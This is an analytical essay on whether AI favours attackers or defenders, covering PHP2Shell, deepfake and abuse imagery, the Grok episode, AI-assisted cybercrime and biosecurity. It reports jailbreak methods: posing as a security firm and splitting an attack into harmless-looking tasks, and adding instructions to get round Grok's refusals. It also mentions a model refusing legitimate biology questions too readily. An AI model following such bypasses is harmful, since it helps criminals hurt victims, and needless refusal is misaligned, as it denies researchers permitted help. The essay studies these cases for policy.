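AI-assisted research turned the theoretical problem into an emergency. Calif, the firm that OpenAI's programme had brought in, began its audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The security company Wiz reported it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported further ways to attack it in September. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear.

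Three friendly teams separately reported the same flaw within two weeks, which suggests that a hostile team could find it too, and one may have done so. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

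The public repair came 71 days after Calif's report. The Foundation's staff worked on it full time and, towards the end, around the clock. They also quietly supplied the repairs to the largest web hosts, to protect as many servers as possible before attackers could study the repairs. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' identifying numbers began circulating online. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported this as a leak one day before the planned disclosure.

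Customers of the big hosts were the best protected, often without doing anything. People who ran their own servers learned of the patch at the same time as most attackers. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had worked. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Many other servers ran outdated versions of PHP, and Arghire reported that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a mass scale shortly after the patches came out.

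No wave of successful attacks followed, at least at first. The security company GreyNoise runs decoy servers that record attempted attacks, and its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses by 28 October. Only two succeeded, the first a week after the repair. Both came from the same address and hit decoys that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. These figures suggest that most attackers didn't have a reliable method, but they can't show how many real servers were compromised, because decoys only record attacks on themselves.

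At least one report describes real damage. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, wrote on 28 October that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. Whittaker's account two days later doesn't mention this, so it is safer to treat it as a single report than as established fact.

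Whittaker credits the quiet distribution of repairs with preventing many break-ins but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't settle this, because the alarm may have prevented attacks by persuading thousands of companies to update within a day. In late November, after the October repair, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened a similar route for attackers.

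All three arrangements in this debate contributed to the repair. A government paid for the audit that found the first sign of the problem. Private companies with hosted models proved how serious it was. An open-source project with public code and a small staff had to write the repair, and millions of separate owners had to install it. AI had the greatest effect on proving the danger, which took Calif less than two weeks. Writing the repair took ten weeks, and installation was still incomplete when Whittaker wrote at the end of October.

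### One weak target against many

People who think AI favours attackers often start by pointing out that an attacker who doesn't care whom he robs needs to find only one weak target, while defenders have to protect all of them. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 99% chance of installing a security update in time. On average, ten will still be exposed, and if their chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are safe is less than one in 20,000.

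AI makes it cheaper to search software for security flaws. In July 2026 Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used a model to look for a way to break into WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, without a password. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* reports that the model ran for a little over ten hours and used roughly $25 of a $200 subscription.

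An unreliable model can also be useful to criminals, because attempts are cheap and a criminal who fails against one company can usually try another. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 22 equally weak networks has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At $85 each, the cost of a run with Opus, 22 runs would cost less than $2,000. However, ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and a real network may have staff who notice the intruder.

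The reply is that defenders can run the same searches on their own code first. A company can scan a program before it ships and before outsiders have seen it. Its engineers know how the program is supposed to work and can test repairs on it. One repair can protect everyone who installs it, so defenders needn't pay for a separate search at each of those 1,000 organisations. If finding the WordPress flaw cost an outsider $25, it needn't have cost the WordPress developers much more. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to catch flaws before release.

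This works best where the same organisation finds the flaw, writes the repair and delivers it. Firefox comes close to that, because Mozilla controls the code and the browser updates itself. WordPress is a harder case. Kues, a defender, found the flaw before attackers did, and many sites received the repair automatically when it came out on 17 July. But Searchlight Cyber says millions remained vulnerable, and attackers then used the flaw to compromise some sites.

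Scanning first also helps less with old software, which attackers have had years to study and can search with the same models. The PHP flaws existed long before either side had AI. Anthropic expects software to become far more secure eventually, as developers catch flaws before release, but it warns of a dangerous period in which AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

Making flaws easier to find also creates work that falls only on defenders. An attacker can drop a false lead, but a maintainer who ignores a report may miss another PHP2Shell. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair.

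Better models would help with some of this, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write repairs as well as find flaws. But neither open weights nor early access to a hosted model will by itself get a repair installed on a server that nobody maintains. Money for maintenance would help more with that. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more reports with about the same number of contributors, and that large technology companies that depend on PHP don't pay their share.

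## What harm have openly released models made easier?

Software updates cannot protect a girl whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of her. People have used AI for sexual images, fraud and malware for several years, so there is evidence to test the claim that open release lowers barriers to these harms. They have also used hosted models for the same purposes, so there is evidence of how hosting companies used their power to intervene.

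### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds sexual images of children online and works to get them removed. Its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the roughly 4,500 they found in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 are from 2025. Between the two years, the number of still images fell by about a third, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts think offenders may have switched to video as the tools became easier to get, but the totals also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports.

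Offenders who use AI to make child sexual abuse material mostly prefer open-weight models, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). They can run the models on their own computers, ask for anything, and be fairly sure that nobody is watching. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and offenders started using them at once. The foundation thinks this may have contributed to the rise in AI-generated abuse videos.

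Offenders can also customise an open-weight model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that lets the model generate one new thing, such as a particular person's face. In December 2025 analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, some of them trained to depict known victims of abuse. The files are small and work offline, so they are very hard to remove from circulation. Offenders are still using free add-ons to make new images of one woman, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her as a child.

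The best evidence that hosting deters some of these offenders comes from dark-web forums. On some forums, offenders warn each other not to use hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban users who try, because the company might keep records that identify them. But Indicator reported the foundation's finding that others had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

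### Downloadable models of real people

Add-on files have also made it easy to fake pictures of adults. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where users share image models. They found 34,439 models, almost all designed to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

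The researchers then went through 15,349 versions of two popular open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled each by hand from its name and description. They identified 2,083 as deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the consent of the person depicted.

The study measures the supply of tools, not the number of abusive pictures. For ethical reasons, the researchers never ran the models. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer were tagged "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose. Some downloads may have produced only harmless pictures. But one download can produce any number of pictures, and the researchers could count only publicly shared models.

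Making a model of a particular person takes about 20 pictures of them, a good home graphics card and 15 minutes. Most users don't need to make their own because they can download one that someone else has uploaded. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded celebrity models, one had uploaded 975. The targets weren't all famous; one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

People could already make fake nudes with Photoshop, but it took skill and time. Hosted image generators usually have filters that make such pictures harder to produce, and a user who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the filters out. This is the clearest case of open weights making harm easier, and it agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' earlier judgement that open image models added considerable risk of this kind.

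### Grok

A hosted model then made altering photographs even easier. On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X got a feature that let them alter real photographs with Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They could type a request such as "remove her clothes", and Grok would post the result publicly. They didn't need to download a model, collect 20 pictures or own a graphics card.

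The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This implies that Grok made about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. A separate analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

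The 23,000 and the Internet Watch Foundation's 6,310 measure different things, so they don't show whether Grok was the bigger source of child abuse material. The campaign group counted pictures of children in bikinis, many of which would not meet the legal definition the foundation applies. Its figure is also an estimate for everything Grok made, while the foundation counts only images its analysts have seen.

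xAI did not need a clever monitoring system to detect the abuse, because the pictures were appearing on a platform with the same owner. Newswav gives the dates of the response. On 9 January, 11 days after the launch, the company limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. By then several countries had banned Grok. The next day, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and even when a post was gone, the picture often remained at its own web address.

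The hosting company had every power that defenders of hosted models describe, but barely used them for 11 days. Commercial pressure did not help much, because its customers were requesting the pictures and most of the people pictured were not customers. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the restrictions came only after widespread harm and public outcry. In October, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its investigation of Grok.

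Still, there was one company to ban, investigate and embarrass, and it could change the feature for everyone at once. Nobody could change every copy of the models on Civitai, because people had already downloaded them millions of times.

### Fraud and malware

Criminals were selling chatbots built on open-weight models by 2023. In July of that year the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, which a seller on a hacking forum advertised for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. The seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer products sold under the same name. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other passed its customers' requests to xAI's hosted Grok, with added instructions to get round Grok's refusals.

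The sellers could evidently build a product on either kind of model, but open weights gave them more secure access. Mistral had no way to switch off the first product, whereas xAI could close the account behind the second.

Attackers who use an open-weight model may still depend on a company to host it. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that used a model to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached it through Hugging Face's hosting service instead of carrying a copy, which would have been very large, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access.

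The more serious documented crimes involved hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, which could stop further attacks but not recover the stolen data.

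None of this measures how much AI has increased fraud. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe such crimes are. A fraudulent email usually contains nothing to show whether a model wrote it, or which one.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers got past the model's refusals by pretending to work for a security firm and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

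Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent the attack, but monitoring limited it. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims. This was a better response than xAI's, but it came too late for the organisations the attackers had already entered.

Open weights were not essential here, because the group chose a hosted model, presumably for its ability, and accepted the risk that the company would notice. A similar group would have less reason to take that risk today. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has since completed one of its ten simulated attacks on a company network. If spies ran it on their own servers, no AI company could close their accounts or warn their victims.

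### Why the record is lopsided

Most of the detailed evidence on AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies, which can read what their customers type. When someone misuses a downloaded model, no company has a log. A list of known incidents will therefore overrepresent hosted models, even if criminals use hosted and downloaded models equally.

Recorded cases could greatly understate the misuse of downloaded models relative to hosted ones. Suppose investigators have recorded 100 cases of misuse with hosted models and 50 with downloaded ones. If they learn of half of the hosted cases but only one in twenty of the downloaded ones, the true numbers are 200 and 1,000. Downloaded models would then account for five times as much misuse, despite appearing safer in the recorded count. These detection rates are invented, and the count can't be corrected because nobody knows the real ones.

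The role of open-weight models in abuse imagery is also hard to measure. Offenders keep models on offline devices and exchange them over encrypted networks that analysts can't see into, so the Internet Watch Foundation expects that far more custom models exist than it can find. Images sometimes contain hidden data about the software that made them, but offenders can remove it, so it is hard to say what share came from open-weight models.

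Misuse of hosted models can also go uncounted. Anthropic may miss some attackers, and a company that finds abuse can choose not to disclose it. Outsiders could measure the Grok episode because the pictures were public, but what people made privately in the standalone app is much harder to estimate. Likewise, researchers could count deepfake models on Civitai because the uploaders had tagged them publicly.

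The units also differ. Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, while users downloaded Civitai's celebrity models 14.9 million times in about two years. The downloaded models would roughly match Grok's total if one download in five led to a single sexual image, and would far exceed it if people typically made dozens with each download.

### Small additions

These gaps make marginal risk hard to measure even for harms that have already happened. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to establish a shared baseline for the comparison. The baseline also depends on who uses the model, since an image model mainly saves a skilled forger time but gives an unskilled teenager a new ability.

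Zhang therefore wants developers to write down what kind of attacker they have in mind before they test a model, including the attacker's skills, money and time. For fake sexual images, that attacker may well be a teenager. During a wave of deepfake abuse in South Korean schools and universities in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. These teenagers resemble the opportunistic attackers in Commey's model, who use whatever is easy to get, and a modest obstacle might have stopped many of them.

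The image models also illustrate Bengio and colleagues' warning that small increments of risk can add up to a large one. When the company Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, it could reasonably have looked like a small addition, because Stable Diffusion had been public for two years and Civitai already had thousands of deepfake models. But Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of new celebrity models jumped that same month and reached almost 2,400 a month by December, when 44% of the Flux add-ons that users posted on Civitai were for making pictures of identifiable people. The numbers had been rising before Flux, so the timing doesn't prove that it caused the jump. The open-weight video models followed in 2025.

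Developers can now point to Flux when they publish another image model, and hosting companies can point to Grok when they loosen their filters.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some protections work regardless of who made an image or how. Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which the Internet Watch Foundation runs with the helpline Childline. According to the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 420 reports in the first half of 2026 included images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that not all of these images were made with AI.

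Once analysts have confirmed that an image is illegal, they can compute a digital fingerprint of it, which websites can use to block copies automatically. This works equally well on photographs, Grok images and the output of downloaded models. But somebody has to find each image first, and an offender can generate a hundred new pictures in an evening, each of which needs its own fingerprint.

Websites that share models can refuse to carry abusive ones. Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making sexual images of children and was removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site that were designed to produce realistic pictures of children. But the site also carried more than 34,000 models of celebrities. At the time, its rules banned suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them.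 The company's choices about what to enforce explain much of the difference. Enforcement on one site has limits, because offenders can trade models on the dark web instead.

Governments can put pressure on these sites and on social networks without controlling any AI model. In September 2026 Ofcom warned technology companies that they had weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Governments can also outlaw the tools or the images. Britain now bans adapting or distributing AI models designed to produce child abuse images, with prison sentences of up to five years, and South Korea has made it a crime to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes. The British government also plans to let authorised bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test whether AI models can produce abuse images, but the law does not require companies to run such tests before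 release.

The law has more gaps elsewhere. When *Harm without limits* came out in early 2026, no US federal law explicitly banned models built to make abuse images, and a US district court had found that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production. The European Union was still negotiating a ban. Unlike a hosting company's rules, a criminal law applies to people who use downloaded models. But the police still have to find them, and offenders who work offline and share nothing leave very little evidence.

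## Could defensive AI keep up with AI-assisted biological attacks?

Biology is the hardest case for the view that wide access to AI favours defenders. Police can try to find someone who shares an abusive image, and websites can block copies of it, but catching someone who releases a contagious virus doesn't stop the disease. An attacker may also need to succeed only once. Defenders can copy a software repair easily, but a factory has to make every dose of vaccine and a nurse has to give it to someone, while the virus spreads by itself.

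In the statement that Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei used Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid vaccine programme, as his example of how slow the defence can be.

### Where the time goes

If an AI model had instantly designed Moderna's Covid vaccine, people would have had it only two days sooner. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out.

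That somewhat understates AI's value, because the design was quick only thanks to years of earlier research on related viruses. Design could take much longer for an unfamiliar virus, and a good model might save months. AI could also help with detection by searching genetic data from hospitals and sewage for anything unusual, but a public body has to pay people to collect the samples. Detection also has more basic problems. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

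Vaccine trials are harder to speed up. AI can help choose where to run them and analyse the results, but volunteers' immune systems take weeks to respond, and researchers must then wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill for a comparison. Regulators can save time by reviewing data as it arrives. In manufacturing, AI might raise a factory's output, but the factory must already exist. Operation Warp Speed saved months by using public money to pay companies to start production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, accepting that the money might be lost.

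Delivery was the slowest step for much of the world. By the end of 2021, more than half of all people had received a Covid vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

A short head start is therefore less useful in biology than in software. Raschka estimates the hosted companies' lead at 93 days, about a quarter of the time from sequence to authorisation. Defenders who got a model that much earlier could design a vaccine in that time, but they couldn't test, make and deliver it. They might do better to spend the time on protection against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air, which they can prepare without knowing which virus is coming. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. That seems right, as long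 as people don't expect AI to remove the delays in trials and factories.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Slow defences are more worrying the more AI helps attackers. OpenAI tried to measure this help before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers commonly report how often an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests, but a determined attacker can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the attacker's role. They assumed a skilled team with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, which could train such a model further but couldn't build one from scratch.

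Researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it on specialist biology material and taught it to search the web better. The altered model still scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" level of risk, at which a model would meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

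The altered model was generally slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. In its own tests, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues considered the marginal risk minimal. They hadn't given the competing models the same extra training, so the real gap was probably even smaller.

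This is a much better test than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own release, and its answer applied to the tools available in August 2025. Anyone can combine the same weights with better data and software years later. The next release will also be compared with a baseline that includes gpt-oss, just as new image models are compared with one that includes Flux.

### Beginners in a laboratory

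A model that answers written questions well may still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment. The research group Active Site tested this with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

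The participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them written procedures or taught them to use the equipment. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

AI may still have helped a little. 69% of the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

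Many people took this result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from experience and can't easily put into words. SecureBio and the research institute RAND then reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that participants also failed because the models often gave wrong advice.

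In one task, participants had to choose materials from a list before starting the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the manual work was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to that rate. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is a weak guide to what a beginner could do now.

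AI helps much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of people using AI for tasks related to biological and other weapons. In one, 57 novices worked on biology problems without a laboratory, and AI made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. Two of the earlier laboratory studies the paper lists had only eight and ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

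Even a large gain in laboratory skill might not increase attacks in proportion, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is a judgement, but doubling that risk would still be serious.

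### What open-weight models know in 2026

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection tested its open-weight model Beam and 12 other open-weight models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses that specialists consider dangerous. The models got between 48% and 61% right. The median expert biologist scored below 31% on questions matched to their own field.

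Reflection also gave the models 398 high-risk requests that they should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, Beam 65% and the larger gpt-oss model 61%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%. The US government's testers found a similar pattern in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

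These refusal rates are for models that nobody has tampered with. Filters on hosted models matter too, because those models can also do dangerous work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, and occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when the outer safeguards were off. The testers thought the model still needed a person's judgement.

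Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan, on paper only, for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to support that and had no group working without AI. The one high score is also hard to dismiss, because anyone assessing the risk of terrorism has to consider the most successful user, not just the typical one. However, the score was for a plan, and nobody tested whether it would have worked.

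### Why attacks have mostly failed

Past attacks are more reassuring than the test scores. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. The list also leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. Most classic agents, such as anthrax, can't cause a pandemic because they don't spread well from person to person.

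Alexander expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so governments would see a small attack first and react. He admits that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack first. This seriously weakens his argument, and the median is also the wrong measure of a danger that comes almost entirely from rare exceptions. The record does show that wanting to cause an epidemic has not been enough to cause one, at least for people without today's models.

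Specialists disagree about how long attackers' lack of skill will keep protecting people. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on this protection, because some kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Machines could also replace some of the skill. Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. People still had to build it, prepare its supplies and fix some breakdowns, and the experiments don't show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous. The owner of such a laboratory can also check what customers ask for.

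### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can already compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This screening works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook, so it is one of the few defences that open release can't undo.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have mostly screened orders voluntarily. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has set common screening rules since 2009. By a common but rough estimate, its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, but an attacker needs only one careless supplier. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*), which implies that the share is lower today.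 It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through.

AI has already exposed a weakness in this defence. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues reported in *Science* that freely available AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software did not reliably recognise. The Microsoft-led team had found the problem in 2023 and kept it confidential while it worked with suppliers and the makers of screening software on a fix, which took about ten months. The updated software caught on average about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. The team had not made any of these proteins, so nobody knew how many would have been harmful.

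Ten months is slow compared with the 71 days that PHP's emergency repair took, but this repair was easier to install because many suppliers use the same few screening programs. The team also found the weakness first, using open tools, but it gave the most sensitive details only to researchers whom an independent biosecurity organisation had vetted.

### Does the law require screening?

The United States took a step towards compulsory screening on 5 November 2026. Under a new national policy, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the requirement over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

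Several specialists quoted there welcomed the policy but saw large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it covers only researchers with federal money, and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover desktop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST, the standards agency that must make the policy work, would get the money it needs.

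Only Congress can extend the requirement to all American buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the legislative text already exists. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would make every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers screen its orders, and would test the screening with audits and simulated attacks. A weaker House bill would support only voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

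An American screening law could reach foreign suppliers, who would have to comply to sell to American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests this might spread screening faster than diplomacy would. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. None of these rules would stop a government that makes its own DNA for a secret weapons programme.

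### What each side contributes

Private companies do most of the practical work of defence, making the DNA, the screening software and the vaccines. But screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. Suppliers that screen therefore have a reason to want a law that makes their competitors do the same, and Hopkins lists industry support among the reasons that screening has gained political momentum. AI companies can filter dangerous requests to hosted models, though this can hinder legitimate biologists. Alexander complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable stopped answering too quickly when he asked about biology, though he added that it had since improved slightly.

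A laboratory blocked by such a filter can use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did. Open research has also produced free screening software, which helps small suppliers that can't afford to develop their own, and tools for designing proteins useful for vaccines. But giving thousands of researchers a better model mostly speeds up vaccine design, which already took only two days in 2020.

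Governments matter most for the slower steps. They approve trials, buy vaccines before anyone knows whether they work, and pay for monitoring that has no commercial customer. They can do all of this without owning or licensing an AI model, but they need to spend the money before an outbreak. The doubts about NIST's budget suggest that this is hard even for a cheap measure like screening. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

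## How fast do safeguards spread from one AI company to the next?

An AI company can save money by skipping safeguards that its competitors use, just as a DNA supplier can by not screening its orders. If one company blocks questions about making a virus and another answers them, an attacker only has to switch companies. How well hosted models protect people therefore depends on the safeguard lag, the time between one developer adopting a safeguard and another adopting a comparable one.

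A company may copy a competitor's safeguard because business customers ask for it, or because lacking it would look negligent after an accident. Published research makes copying easier. Shared standards may help too. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) argue that if good practice becomes normal, developers can stay competitive without compromising on safety. A law can also require companies to adopt a safeguard.

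Safeguards cost money and can drive users away. A filter for biological questions needs computing power to check requests and answers, and biologists it blocks may take their work elsewhere. Careful testing also takes time, which a competitor can use to get ahead.

### Why a race can make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this last problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

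Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). If μ is small, teams are so similar that dropping precautions can easily decide the race, whereas skill usually decides it if μ is large. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

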